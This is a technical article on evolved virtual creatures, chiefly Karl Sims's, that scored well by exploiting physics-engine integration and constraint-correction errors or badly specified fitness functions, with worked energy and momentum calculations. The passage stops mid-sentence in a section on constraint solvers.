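# Evolved virtual creatures that gained energy from physics-engine errors

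## Virtual creatures and the energy balance of a physics engine

A virtual creature is a simulated body with a controller. An evolutionary algorithm usually produces both by copying designs, changing them at random and selecting among them. A physics engine computes how the simulated bodies move, touch and push each other. Researchers have evolved virtual creatures to swim, walk and jump. The best known are those the computer artist and researcher Karl Sims published in 1994.

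In one of Sims's early swimming experiments, creatures made of blocks swam unrealistically fast by twitching their small parts very quickly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes that Sims co-authored, explains that the fast motion let arithmetic errors build up in the engine, which gave the swimmers energy that their muscles had not supplied. Such behaviour is a numerical exploit, meaning that it scores well only because of an error in the simulated physics. Other creatures have leapt into the air by striking their own limbs together, or drifted over a floor while partly sunk into it.

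### How a creature is bred

Each of Sims's creatures starts as a genotype, a coded description that the program can copy and alter. The genotype is a graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows. Each node gives the dimensions of one rigid block, the type of joint that connects it to its parent block, and that joint's limits. An arrow specifies where on the parent the next block attaches, at what angle and scale, and whether it is mirrored. Several arrows can lead to the same node, so one description of a leg can produce four legs. An arrow that returns to its own node produces a chain of segments, as in a snake. The finished body plan is called the creature's morphology.

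The nodes also hold the controller. Sensors measure joint angles, contacts and the direction of a light. Small computing units, which Sims called neurons, add, compare or store values, or produce oscillating signals. Effectors turn the results into muscle forces at the joints, and each effector has a maximum strength proportional to the cross-section of the parts it connects. The work a muscle can do in one stroke is therefore at most its maximum torque times the angle through which the joint turns.

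The program grows the body from the genotype, places it in a simulated world and lets it move for about ten seconds. A fitness function then scores the motion. Sims scored swimmers by the speed of their centre of mass, with extra weight on the last part of the trial so that a single push at the start would not win. He scored walkers by horizontal speed and jumpers by the maximum height of their lowest part. None of these scores contains a term for energy. Sims suggested dividing distance by energy consumed as future work, but if that score counted only the muscles' work, it would favour energy gained from physics errors even more.

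Sims usually kept a population of 300 creatures. In each generation, the highest-scoring fifth survived and their offspring replaced the rest, with the highest scorers having the most offspring. Some offspring had one parent and others combined the graphs of two, and random mutations altered the copies. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations, and 100 generations took around three hours on 32 processors of a Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer of the time. On the page for *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, a four-minute film of the results, Sims (1994) also mentions a reel of outtakes, "Virtual Creature Bloopers", that shows unexpected ways of cheating.

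*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 on mid-range PCs with a commercial physics engine. They kept the population of 300 and the 50 to 100 generations, and a run took four to eight hours on one machine. In *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, Taylor (2014) credited the creatures' beautiful movements as much to the simulated physics as to the controllers, so a flaw in the physics can shape the movements too.

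### One pass of the engine's loop

A physics engine computes motion in discrete steps rather than continuously. It stores the position and velocity of every part at one moment, then calculates their values a short interval later. This interval is the time step, *h*. Taylor and Massey generally used a step of 0.05 seconds, so a ten-second trial took 200 steps. Sims typically used one to five steps for each thirtieth of a second, or 300 to 1,500 steps in ten seconds.

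Within each step, the engine adds up the forces on each part from gravity, muscles, water drag, and any springs that stop a joint from bending too far. Collision detection finds the parts that touch or overlap, and the penetration depth *d* is how far they overlap. Collision response pushes them apart, either with an impulse, which changes their momentum at once, or with a penalty force, which acts like a spring and grows with *d*. Joints also need forces to keep two blocks that share a hinge from drifting apart. In many engines, a constraint solver computes the joint and contact forces together.

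Then comes the integrator, the rule that computes the next positions and velocities from the present ones and the forces. In its simplest form it reads:

new velocity = old velocity + *h* × acceleration

new position = old position + *h* × velocity

The acceleration changes during the real interval, but this rule treats it as constant. More elaborate integrators sample the forces several times per step.

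The *Simulation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a physics engine for robotics and machine learning, gives the code for one complete simulation step. The engine first checks the stored positions and velocities. It then computes everything that depends on position, including collisions, followed by everything that depends on velocity, such as damping. Next it computes the muscle forces, then the accelerations and constraint forces. Finally, the integrator advances the state by one time step. If a checked value is invalid or too large, the engine automatically resets the simulation.

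Other engines order the work differently. Unity's *The simulation pipeline* lists collision detection, constraint solving and integration in that order, while Genesis World's *Theory and Modeling* places forward dynamics (calculating accelerations from forces) before collision detection and constraint solving. Genesis can also divide each time step into smaller substeps. According to CryEngine's *In Depth Simulation Description*, that engine gets its main collision data, including penetration depth, from a static intersection check, then runs the contact solver on each group of connected bodies. Bodies may therefore already overlap when the engine detects contact. If the time step is long enough, a fast body can pass through a thin one between two states without overlapping it in either. The manual for Box2D, an engine for two-dimensional games, calls this tunneling and describes special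 algorithms to prevent it.

Every stage that changes a velocity or a position also changes the creature's mechanical energy, whether or not a muscle has done any work.

### The balance for energy

A creature's mechanical energy has three parts. Kinetic energy *K* belongs to motion, gravitational energy *G* to height, and elastic energy *S* to anything that springs back, such as soft tissue, a joint pressed against its limit or a penalty force that holds two bodies apart. Over any stretch of simulated time the changes should satisfy

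Δ*K* + Δ*G* + Δ*S* = *M* + *X* − *Q*

where *M* is the work of the muscles, *X* is the work of outside forces other than gravity and drag, and *Q* is the energy that friction, drag and inelastic impacts remove. Gravity does not appear on the right because Δ*G* already accounts for it. Spurious energy is the remainder:

*R* = Δ*K* + Δ*G* + Δ*S* − *M* − *X* + *Q*

Suppose a 2-kilogram creature starts at rest and ends its trial moving at 3 metres per second, with its centre of mass 0.1 metres higher and its springs slack at both the start and the end. Its kinetic energy has risen by 9 joules and its gravitational energy by about 2. If the muscles did 8 joules of work, friction removed 1 joule and nothing outside pushed the creature, then the engine added *R* = 9 + 2 − 8 + 1 = 4 joules.

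The energy balance is especially simple for Sims's swimmers. He simulated water by turning gravity off and adding a drag force on each moving surface. The water stayed still, so it could only take energy from a creature. The kinetic energy of a swimmer that starts at rest with no stretched springs can therefore never exceed the total work of its muscles. The drag was proportional to velocity, and power is force times velocity, so a body that pushes the same surfaces through the water twice as fast needs four times the muscle power.

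*R* can also be negative, in which case the simulation loses energy for no physical reason and the creature moves more sluggishly than it should. Engines still err in both directions. In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated an undamped pendulum in three current engines at their default settings. With no muscles, outside work or losses, its total energy should have stayed constant. Over 3,000 frames, Isaac Sim lost 3.4 per cent of the initial energy and Newton lost 2.2 per cent, while Genesis gained 4.1 per cent. These errors are small, but they set no upper limit on what a creature could gain, because the pendulum had no muscles to repeat a movement that added energy and had not been bred for speed.

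Energy errors depend on an engine's settings as well as on which engine is used. *Kamino* (2026) describes a test on a four-bar linkage, a closed loop of rigid bars, whose joints had no friction or damping, so mechanical energy should again have stayed constant. In MJWarp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, stiffer joint settings slowed the loss of energy but could also add energy, and the medium setting added the most.

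Tracking the energy balance is fairly simple. MuJoCo can compute the potential and kinetic energy, which make up the left side of the balance, at every step if the user turns the option on. The experimenter still has to add up the muscle work and the losses.

### The balance for momentum

A creature's momentum, *P* = Σ*mv*, is the sum of mass times velocity over all its parts. Muscles and joints act between parts of the same creature, and their forces come in equal and opposite pairs, so they cannot change the total. Only outside forces can, which here include gravity, drag and the push of the ground. The change in momentum, Δ*P*, should equal *J*, the sum of the outside forces, each multiplied by the time for which it acts. Any difference, Δ*P* − *J*, is a momentum leak.

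The energy and momentum balances detect different faults. If an engine error throws two resting parts of 1 kilogram each in opposite directions at 1 metre per second, it creates 1 joule of energy but leaves the total momentum at zero. If an error reverses the velocity of a gliding creature, the momentum changes sign but the kinetic energy stays the same. Separate balances are also useful for an ordinary walking step, in which a foot that does not slip receives momentum from the ground but no energy, because the point of contact does not move.

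Abderezaei, Nechyporenko and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation*, measured a momentum error in a method that represents a solid box as a cluster of small spheres. After each movement, the method pulls the spheres back into the shape of the box. These internal corrections should leave the total momentum *P* unchanged, but rounding errors change it slightly each time, and the team writes that "ghost forces accumulate". The team had written a correction for this. When they removed its linear part and pushed a 4-kilogram box across a floor, the momentum was wrong by 0.12 kilogram-metres per second after two seconds and by 6.88 after ten, and the box ended 3.95 metres from its proper place. The push was 17 newtons and friction opposed it with about 15.7, so the momentum after ten seconds should have been about 13, and the error was more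 than half of that.

A physics engine can conserve total momentum and still distribute it wrongly among objects. In the same tests as the pendulum, Wang and colleagues simulated a Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which one swinging ball knocks the last ball out of a row. In Isaac Sim and Newton, the outgoing ball received about a fifth to a quarter of the share of momentum it receives in reality. The other balls may have kept the missing momentum, in which case the total would still be correct.

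### Creatures that fall over

A creature can also score well without doing what its experimenter intended, even when the physics has no errors. When Sims first bred creatures for speed on land, he scored their average ground velocity over ten seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and moved by falling over. Some also somersaulted to extend the motion.

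The energy for this was real and came from gravity. When a uniform pole of height *L* topples about its foot, its gravitational energy becomes rotational energy, and its tip hits the ground at √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. For a 2-metre pole that is 7.7 metres per second, with no muscle work. The centre of mass also moves sideways by half the pole's height, so doubling the height doubles the distance scored. Throughout the fall, Δ*G* is negative, Δ*K* is positive, and *R* is zero.

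Sims changed the trial procedure without changing the laws of motion. He ran each simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled at its lowest stable height, and only then began scoring. In later contests, where two creatures competed for a cube, he also started taller creatures further back so they could not win by falling onto it.

Peter Krčah met a similar problem when he bred jumpers on a different simulation platform. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of mass reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. Krčah then scored the height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start, and some creatures improved their results nearly tenfold. These creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long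 thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the heavy end came down.

The first result of the evolution program described in *Genetic Robots* was also a tall stick that fell over. Taylor and Massey found a variant that did not depend on height. Some of their creatures began the trial folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass and raised the score without sustained swimming.

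Lehman and colleagues classify the falling creatures of Sims and Krčah as products of badly specified fitness functions, and the twitching swimmers as products of bugs that evolution revealed. The energy balance gives this division a physical basis. The falling creatures would also appear in a perfect physics engine, and a better fitness function or a different starting position is enough to remove them. The twitching swimmers would have slowed in a perfect engine to the speed their muscles could sustain against drag.

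## Time integration errors and the swimmers that twitched

The twitching swimmers evolved in Sims's first physics simulator, which used what Lehman and colleagues call "a simple Euler method" for time integration. The name usually means explicit Euler, which calculates each step entirely from the state at the start of that step. The method worked well for typical motion, but errors built up in faster motion because it holds acceleration constant through each step. These errors would appear even if the computer did perfect arithmetic.

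### How explicit Euler feeds an oscillation

The simplest motion that shows the error is a part swinging back and forth on a spring. Let *x* be its distance from the rest position, *v* its velocity, *m* its mass and *k* the stiffness of the spring. Its acceleration is −ω²*x*, where ω = √(*k*/*m*) is the angular frequency, or 2π times the number of swings per second. Explicit Euler gives

new *v* = *v* − *h*ω²*x*

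new *x* = *x* + *hv*

The energy of the oscillation is *E* = ½*m*(*v*² + ω²*x*²). When the new values go into this formula, the term −2*h*ω²*xv* from the velocity cancels the term +2*h*ω²*xv* from the position. What remains is

new *E* = (1 + *h*²ω²) × *E*

The factor is always greater than one. On a graph of velocity against position, with suitably scaled axes, the true motion follows a circle. Explicit Euler moves along the tangent at each step, so it always ends up outside the circle. In *Numerical Methods*, a talk for game programmers, Catto (2015) reaches the same result by calculating that the amplitude is multiplied by √(1 + *h*²ω²) at each step.

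With a step of 0.001 seconds, each step multiplies the energy of a 1 Hz oscillation by 1 + *h*²ω² = 1.0000395, so the energy grows by about 4 per cent in one second. At 10 Hz the factor per step is 1.00395, which multiplies the energy by about 51 in one second. Over a time *t* the energy grows roughly as e^(*h*ω²*t*), so a tenfold increase in frequency makes the exponent a hundred times larger. To limit the 10 Hz oscillation to a 4 per cent gain in one second, the engine would need steps of 10 microseconds.

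Lehman and colleagues do not give the step of the early simulator, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not reconstruct Sims's runs. Drag would also have hidden the error at low speeds. If a drag force −*cv* acts on the part, where *c* is the drag coefficient, the long-run energy factor per step becomes

1 − *hc*/*m* + *h*²ω²

The oscillation dies away while *h*ω² is smaller than *c*/*m* and grows once it is larger. A slow paddle can therefore look normal in the same engine that adds energy to a fast twitch. Gaffer On Games' *Integration Basics* gives an example with a mass of 1 kilogram, a spring constant of 15 and a damping coefficient of 0.1. The real oscillation shrinks, but under explicit Euler it gains energy. By the formula above, the simulated oscillation dies away only if the step is shorter than about 6.7 milliseconds.

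### Small parts on strong muscles

The error has a simple form for any force, whether it comes from a spring, a muscle or the water. In one step a force *F* changes the velocity by *hF*/*m*, while the part moves a distance *hv*. The kinetic energy rises by *Fhv* + (*hF*)²/2*m*, but force times distance accounts for only *Fhv*. The surplus is

(*hF*)²/2*m*

and it is never negative. For a given force, a part with half the mass receives twice the surplus.

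Sims's muscle rule made large forces on small parts possible. A muscle's strength depends on the larger cross-section of the two parts it connects, so a small flap on a large trunk has a muscle sized for the trunk. If a mutation halves the flap's length, width and thickness but leaves the trunk alone, the maximum torque stays the same, while the flap's moment of inertia about the hinge (its resistance to being turned) falls to 1/32. The muscle can then give the flap 32 times the angular acceleration. If strength depended on the flap's own cross-section, the torque would drop to a quarter and the acceleration would rise only eightfold.

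The error builds up from swing to swing only if some force pulls the part back harder the further it moves. A muscle that followed a fixed rhythm, whatever the angle of its joint, would not cause runaway growth. The springs at the joint limits of Sims's creatures supplied such a force. A controller could also create one by connecting a joint-angle sensor to the muscle of the same joint, which makes the muscle behave like a spring. If the torque per unit of angle stays fixed while the flap shrinks by half in every dimension, ω² rises 32-fold. A flap that swung at 1 Hz now swings at 5.7 Hz, and at a step of 0.001 seconds its energy grows by a factor of about 3.5 each second instead of by 4 per cent. The damping rate from drag only doubles, because drag depends on area and so falls more slowly than mass.

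This explanation of the small parts is an inference, since Lehman and colleagues do not mention muscle strength. It also assumes that the early simulator already used the same strength rule as the published one.

### From a fast flap to a fast swimmer

Energy in a flap is useless to a swimmer unless the flap pushes on the water. In Sims's water, the drag on each exposed surface opposed the part of its velocity perpendicular to the surface, in proportion to that velocity and to the surface's area:

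*F* = −κ*Av*ₙ

Here *A* is the area, *v*ₙ the perpendicular velocity and κ a constant for the water, so κ*A* takes the place of *c*. A surface that slides edge-on experiences no force. A flap that faces and sweeps backwards pushes the creature forwards.

Because the force is proportional to velocity, the momentum a flap gains in one sweep is κ*A* times the distance it covers, at any speed. If the flap returns along the same path at the same angle, it loses all of that momentum. A swimmer therefore has to make the return stroke differently, for example by turning the flap edge-on or by moving several joints out of phase, as a snake does. Each beat then adds a fixed amount of momentum, so beating faster adds it more often.

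If we ignore the motion of the trunk, a flap with *c* = 1 kilogram per second that sweeps 0.1 metres face-on and returns edge-on gives the creature 0.1 newton-seconds of impulse per beat. The average thrust is 0.1 newtons at one beat per second and 1 newton at ten. If the rest of the body has a drag coefficient of 5 kilograms per second, the creature cruises at 0.02 metres per second at the slower rate and 0.2 metres per second at the faster one.

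The faster beat requires more power and force. If the face-on sweep takes half of each cycle, the flap loses 0.02 joules per beat to the water at the slow rate and 0.2 joules at the fast one, so the power rises from 0.02 to 2 watts. The force it must exert rises from 0.2 to 2 newtons. A muscle limited to 0.5 newtons could not sustain the faster sweep in a correct simulation, but under explicit Euler, integration errors can make up the shortfall.

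In this account, the water provides all the thrust, so the creature's momentum budget balances. The error appears only in the energy budget, because the water takes more energy from the creature than its muscles put in.

### Drag that reverses a part

The drag force itself offers a second possible source of energy. If drag alone acts on a part, explicit Euler gives

new *v* = (1 − *hc*/*m*) × *v*

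When *hc*/*m* is below 1, the part slows down as it should. Between 1 and 2, it reverses direction at every step while losing speed. Above 2, it reverses at every step and gains speed. Lawlor's university lecture *Stable Simulation* gives the same update for an object in air. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Simulating Newtonian Particles* describes a class spreadsheet in which very high wind resistance and a long time step reverse the velocity.

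For a flat slab moving face-on, drag and mass are both proportional to area, so the area cancels and *hc*/*m* depends on the thickness. If a slab 4 centimetres thick has a value of 0.8, one of 2 centimetres has 1.6 and reverses direction at every step. A slab of 1 centimetre has 3.2, and each step multiplies its speed by 2.2 and its energy by nearly 5. On screen, it would look like a thin part twitching as fast as the simulation can show.

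Taylor and Massey made drag proportional to the square of the velocity in their version of Sims's underwater environment. In an explicit step, the multiplier then includes the part's speed, so a part can cross the limit just by moving fast enough. Neither they nor Lehman and colleagues report a swimmer that gained energy from overcorrected drag. Thin flaps and rapid twitching would be consistent with overcorrected drag, but also with the growing oscillation.

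### The same oscillation under other integrators

Semi-implicit Euler differs from the explicit rule in one place. It computes the new velocity first and then uses that new velocity to update the position:

new *v* = *v* − *h*ω²*x*

new *x* = *x* + *h* × (new *v*)

The step takes the same amount of computation, but the errors now partly cancel. The part loses a little energy near the ends of the swing, where the force is large, and gains a little near the middle, where it moves fast. Its energy rises and falls within each swing and returns to its starting value.

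Implicit Euler evaluates both the acceleration and the velocity at the end of the step. The engine must solve an equation to find them, which is easy for one spring but takes a lot of computation for a whole creature. Catto points out that this is explicit Euler run backwards in time, so the energy is divided by 1 + *h*²ω² at each step. A creature that twitched under this rule would lose energy.

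Fourth-order Runge–Kutta (RK4) combines four samples of the forces in each step. For the oscillator, each step multiplies the energy by 1 − (*h*ω)⁶/72 + (*h*ω)⁸/576. The energy loss is very small when the steps are short, and the energy grows only when *h*ω is above √8, or about 2.83.

| Method | Energy after each step | Stable range | 10 Hz motion after 1 s, *h* = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | × (1 + *h*²ω²) | none | about 51 times the energy |
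| Semi-implicit Euler | rises and falls, no trend | *h*ω below 2 | within about 3 per cent |
| Implicit Euler | ÷ (1 + *h*²ω²) | all steps | about 2 per cent left |
| RK4 | × (1 − (*h*ω)⁶/72 + (*h*ω)⁸/576) | *h*ω up to 2.83 | loss below one millionth |

RK4 needs roughly four times as much computation per step. With a step of 0.004 seconds, which makes the total computation about equal, it still loses less than 0.1 per cent of the 10 Hz motion's energy in one second.

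A stable simulation can still be inaccurate. Catto ran semi-implicit Euler with *h* = 0.1 seconds and raised the oscillation frequency in stages. At *h*ω = 1.6 the motion was badly distorted but still bounded, and at 2.4 it blew up. Catto's rule of thumb is to take at least four steps per oscillation. Four steps correspond to *h*ω of about 1.6, where the highest energy within a swing is about eight times the lowest. Catto still recommends the method for games, arguing that rigid-body collisions are already so inaccurate that the precision of Runge–Kutta is unnecessary.

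A creature might still gain energy from this temporary error. The error cancels only over a complete swing, and the spring at a joint limit acts only while the joint is past the limit. For example, suppose a part reaches a limit spring with *h*ω = 0.5 at speed 1 under the semi-implicit rule. If one step ends just past the limit, the part leaves at speed 1.022, with 4.5 per cent more energy. If the step ends half a step's travel past the limit, the part leaves with 1.2 per cent less energy. Random bounces would mix gains and losses, but a controller evolved to hit the limit at the right moment could collect mostly gains, although no published case identifies this mechanism.

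Joints between moving parts add velocity-dependent forces, which change how the integration methods rank. MuJoCo's documentation includes a complicated pendulum that quickly diverges under two of the engine's single-step integrators. It loses energy under a third, which treats velocity-dependent forces implicitly, and conserves energy well under RK4. But when velocity-dependent forces are large, as with strong damping, the documentation notes that implicit methods can be much more stable than RK4. A swimmer with several joints in thick water is subject to both joint forces and strong damping.

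Explicit Euler is now rarely the default integrator. MuJoCo does not offer it, because semi-implicit Euler is "strictly better". DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* describes a semi-implicit scheme as the robotics engine's default, and *Comparison and Evaluation of Different Simulation Environments for Rigid Body Systems* (Shao, Dahmen and Roßmann, 2025) describes semi-implicit and implicit methods as the common choices. Some simulators still offer explicit Euler. ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II* lists it among the biomechanics simulator's integrators but warns that it is unstable for stiff systems.

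### Long bodies that spin faster by themselves

Rotation can produce the same growth without any spring. A ball has the same moment of inertia about every axis, but a rod turns far more easily about its length than end over end. If a rod does both at once, the axis of the end-over-end tumbling circles round the rod, as seen from the rod itself. For a rod with a symmetrical cross-section, it circles at the frequency

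Ω = *s* × (1 − *I*ₐ/*I*ₜ)

where *s* is the spin rate about the length, *I*ₐ is the moment of inertia about that axis and *I*ₜ is the moment of inertia for tumbling. In an engine's equations the gyroscopic torque, a term that depends on the square of the angular velocity, produces this circling. An explicit step treats it exactly like the oscillator and multiplies the energy of the tumbling by 1 + *h*²Ω². For a ball or a cube, Ω is zero and nothing happens.

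Programmers have seen this effect in several engines. A comment in the code of OPAL, a software layer over the Open Dynamics Engine (ODE), describes a correction for freely spinning bodies, usually only long, thin ones, that gain angular velocity "through explicit integrator inaccuracy". In a Unity forum thread, *Articulation Bodies appear to be broken with 0 damping?*, a user reported that a free-floating box with sides in the ratio 1:1:5 kept spinning faster with gravity and damping switched off, after starting at 3 radians per second about each of two axes. Nobody in the thread established which integration rule was responsible. With explicit integration and a step of 0.02 seconds, the tumbling energy of such a box would grow by about 17 per cent in the first second and nearly ten-thousandfold in a minute.

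Semi-implicit Euler does not fix this problem. When Catto used it on a spinning capsule, the simulation became unstable because the velocity update still extrapolates the gyroscopic torque from the old velocity. Many engines left the torque out, as Catto did for years. Without it, a creature's slender staff spun too much in one game, and the test capsule spun forever. Solving for the torque implicitly restored the tumbling, but the capsule gradually lost kinetic energy.

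In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov, who developed the MuJoCo engine, found that the game engines Havok and PhysX ignored these velocity-dependent forces. One of their tests used a floating humanoid with no gravity, contacts or muscles, whose energy should have stayed constant. Runge–Kutta integration conserved it orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. In a separate test, engines that store each body's position in space conserved total linear momentum more accurately than MuJoCo, which stores joint angles. Sims's published system also used joint coordinates, so it could have failed to conserve momentum as well as energy, though no account of its creatures reports momentum errors.

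Current engines still differ in how well they conserve rotational energy. MuJoCo now has a midpoint method that conserves the rotational energy of a free body exactly, but it applies only to single bodies in a vacuum, which excludes every part of a jointed swimmer. In *Implement new gyro motion integration method*, Avian contributor unpairedbracket (2026) showed that the engine's existing method keeps the size of the angular momentum steady but lets the energy drift. A long, thin bar loses energy and a thin, wide plate gains it. Unlike explicit Euler, this method limits the gain, because the size of the angular momentum is fixed. A thin disc that goes from spinning flat to tumbling edge over edge can at most double its energy.

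### The adaptive integrator of 1994

The system that Sims published in 1994 used a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which was presumably the fix for the twitching swimmers. This method computes a fourth-order and a fifth-order estimate of the new state from almost the same force samples, and uses the difference between them to estimate the step's error. If the error is too large, the engine discards the step and tries a shorter one. If the error is very small, the engine can make the next step longer. The error of a single fourth-order step shrinks with the fifth power of the step length *h*, so halving the step reduces the error about 32-fold. The step length in Sims's system depended on how the creature moved, whereas a later soft-robot simulator based it on the size of the body.

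At five steps per 1/30-second frame, the most Sims usually used, *h* is 1/150 second, so a 10 Hz motion gets 15 steps per cycle. With that step size, explicit Euler would multiply the energy of an undamped 10 Hz oscillator by about 34 billion in one second. RK4 would lose about 1 per cent of the energy in the same time.

Unlike ordinary RK4, Fehlberg's variant adds energy to an oscillator when the steps are small. With his usual coefficients, the fourth-order estimate multiplies the energy by about 1 + (*h*ω)⁶/187 at each step. For the 10 Hz motion at five steps per frame, the gain is 0.4 per cent per second. At one step per frame, the full formula gives a gain of nearly 6 per cent per step. The error control has to reject steps that long, and how well it does so depends on the tolerance, which Sims did not state.

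Twitching could also make a creature miss a round of reproduction, whatever its score. A fast twitch forces the integrator to take shorter steps, so the trial takes longer to compute. Sims's parallel program started each new generation without waiting for every trial to finish, and it left creatures with slow trials out of that round.

An error tolerance limits the estimated error of each step, but not the total error. If 300 steps in a ten-second trial each made a velocity 0.1 per cent too high, the final velocity would be 35 per cent too high and the kinetic energy 82 per cent too high. In a steady motion, the errors can easily have the same sign because each swing repeats the last. The tolerance is also not defined in terms of energy, so a small error in the velocity of a heavy trunk can represent more energy than a large error in the velocity of a flap.

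The error estimate also relies on forces changing smoothly within the step. They do for a swimmer in open water, except when a joint reaches its limit, but not when parts collide. Erez and colleagues found that Runge–Kutta's large advantage vanished once their models touched the ground or each other. In Sims's system, fast collisions produced impulses, which the error estimate did not cover.

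## Joint constraints, position correction and the creatures that blew apart

The joints of Sims's published creatures could not come apart because his engine stored the position of one root block and the angles of the joints, and calculated the positions of all the other blocks from these. Programmers call this method reduced coordinates. Many other engines store the position and orientation of each part separately and then calculate forces to hold the parts together. These forces are never exactly right, so gaps open at the joints, and the usual way of closing a gap gives the parts extra velocity.

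### Two ways to store a jointed body

A free block needs six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation, so five separate blocks need 30. If four hinges connect the blocks, reduced coordinates need only ten numbers: six for the root block and one angle for each hinge. Because no values of these ten numbers can describe a creature with an open joint, an integration error can give a hinge the wrong angle or speed but cannot pull it apart.

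*Rigid Body Simulation and Evolution of Virtual Creatures* (Fontijne, 2000) describes reduced coordinates and multipliers as the two main approaches to joints. Multipliers are unknown joint forces that the engine solves for. The computing time of early methods grew with the cube of the body's size. Featherstone's reduced-coordinate algorithm, which both Sims and Fontijne used, takes time proportional to the body's size, as does a multiplier method that David Baraff published in 1996.

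Multipliers have an advantage when a body contains a closed loop. If the last segment of a chain connects back to the first, the joint angles are no longer independent, so reduced coordinates need an extra constraint to keep the loop closed. Taylor and Massey named loops and multiple contacts as the situations that constraint solvers might handle better. Both approaches are still in use. MuJoCo works in joint coordinates, while Rapier's *integration parameters* distinguish "multibody joints" from "impulse joints", which its solver has to hold together.

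### How a constraint solver holds a joint

NVIDIA's *1d Constraint Formulation* (2024) sets out the multiplier method for the PhysX engine. For one joint and one direction in space, let *C* be the gap between the two points that should coincide. The joint requires *C* = 0. The solver adjusts velocities rather than positions, so it requires instead that the gap stop changing:

rate of change of *C* = *Jv* = 0

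Here *v* lists the velocities of both parts, and *J* is a row of coefficients that converts them into the speed at which the two points separate. A ball-and-socket joint needs three such rows and a hinge needs five.

The engine first applies gravity, muscles and drag, which leaves the points separating at some speed *u*. It then looks for the impulse that cancels *u*. The impulses on the two parts are equal and opposite, so a single multiplier, λ, fixes both. If the parts do not rotate, it is

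λ = −*u* / (1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂)

Suppose the muscles leave two 1-kilogram parts separating at 0.1 metres per second. The solver stops the separation by applying an impulse of 0.05 newton-seconds to each part, in opposite directions. This removes all 0.0025 joules of kinetic energy in their relative motion. When the solver meets this velocity rule exactly, the impulses never add kinetic energy, so a creature cannot gain energy from the rule alone.

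A creature has several joints, and correcting one disturbs its neighbours, so many solvers go through the list of joints repeatedly. If three 1-kilogram parts are joined in a row and the first is moving away from the other two at 1 metre per second, correcting the first joint gives the first two parts a speed of 0.5 metres per second. Correcting the second joint then gives the last two parts a speed of 0.25, so the first joint separates again at 0.25. Each further pass reduces that separation speed to a quarter of its previous value, leaving about 0.004 metres per second after four passes.

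Box2D (2024) gives four to eight passes as typical for games. ODE's *Manual* describes two solvers, the faster of which makes 20 passes by default. The slower one solves the whole system at once and is more accurate, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of constraint rows.

Gaps would open even if every velocity were perfect. A part that turns about a pin should follow a circle, but the engine moves it in a straight line for the whole step, much as explicit Euler moves an oscillation along the tangent. If the part's centre is a distance *r* from the pin and turns at ω radians per second, one step opens a gap of about

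½*rh*²ω²

For *r* = 0.2 metres and ω = 5, the gap is 6 millimetres with a step of 0.05 seconds and 0.25 millimetres with a step of 0.01 seconds. The velocity rule stops a gap from growing but doesn't close it, so these errors build up from step to step, which programmers call drift.

### The energy in a correction

Baumgarte stabilization, which takes its name from the author of a 1972 paper, closes the gap by changing the target velocity. If the gap is *d*, the solver no longer aims for zero separation speed. It makes the two points approach each other at

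β*d*/*h*

where β is a fraction between 0 and 1. During the next step they move β*d* closer, which leaves a gap of (1 − β)*d*. With β = 0.2, the gap halves in about three steps and falls below 1 per cent of its original size after 21. This is the default in ODE, which recommends values from 0.1 to 0.8.

The approach velocity carries kinetic energy that no muscle supplied:

½*m*(β*d*/*h*)²

For two free parts that do not rotate, *m* is *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂), which is half a kilogram for a pair of 1-kilogram parts. If one part is much heavier than the other, *m* is approximately the mass of the lighter part.

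With *m* = 1 kilogram, β = 0.2 and a gap of 1 centimetre, a step of 0.05 seconds gives an approach speed of 0.04 metres per second and adds 0.0008 joules. A step of 0.01 seconds gives a speed of 0.2 metres per second and adds 0.02 joules, 25 times as much.

Short steps usually produce smaller gaps too, so this does not make them worse overall. The gap from straight-line motion shrinks with the square of *h*, so the approach speed it causes shrinks in proportion to *h*. The 25-fold increase applies to gaps whose size does not depend on the step, such as one left by misplacing the parts before the simulation starts.

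The choice of β matters just as much, since moving from the bottom to the top of ODE's recommended range multiplies the energy by 64. NVIDIA warns that a larger β closes gaps faster but risks adding energy. Even so, one of the two PhysX solvers uses β = 1, and users cannot change it. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, that solver closes a 1-centimetre gap at 1 metre per second. The other solver moves the parts after every pass and sets β to one divided by the square root of the number of passes. Correcting the full gap in each pass would need very high temporary velocities, which would spread to the other joints and produce excessive friction.

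Box2D describes Baumgarte stabilization as crude but needing little computation, and warns that it can create energy and jitter unless it is tuned carefully. Some alternative solvers keep the correction out of the velocities. Engines often correct overlaps at contacts the same way they correct gaps at joints.

The solver normally removes much of the added energy. In the next step the gap is smaller, so the target speed is lower, and the solver slows the parts it has just accelerated. But if the joint has turned in the meantime, some of the added velocity now points in a direction in which the joint can move freely, and the solver does not remove that part.

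A creature could in principle collect this energy the way a child pumps a swing. Suppose a small, heavy part is swinging 20 centimetres from its pin, and an error opens a 1-centimetre gap at the end of the swing, where the part is momentarily still. Opening the gap there takes no kinetic energy from the part. If the engine then closes the gap while the part is moving fast, it pulls the part inwards from 21 to 20 centimetres. Angular momentum about the pin stays the same, so the speed rises by 5 per cent and the kinetic energy by about 10 per cent. For a 1-kilogram part moving at 1 metre per second, the gain is about 0.05 joules, more than 60 times the 0.0008 joules in the earlier example. The position correction does the work that the child's muscles do on a real swing. The gain would be smaller if the engine closed most of the gap before the part reached full speed.

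### What leaves large gaps

A solver that stops too early leaves the joint separating at some speed *e*. One step later, the gap is

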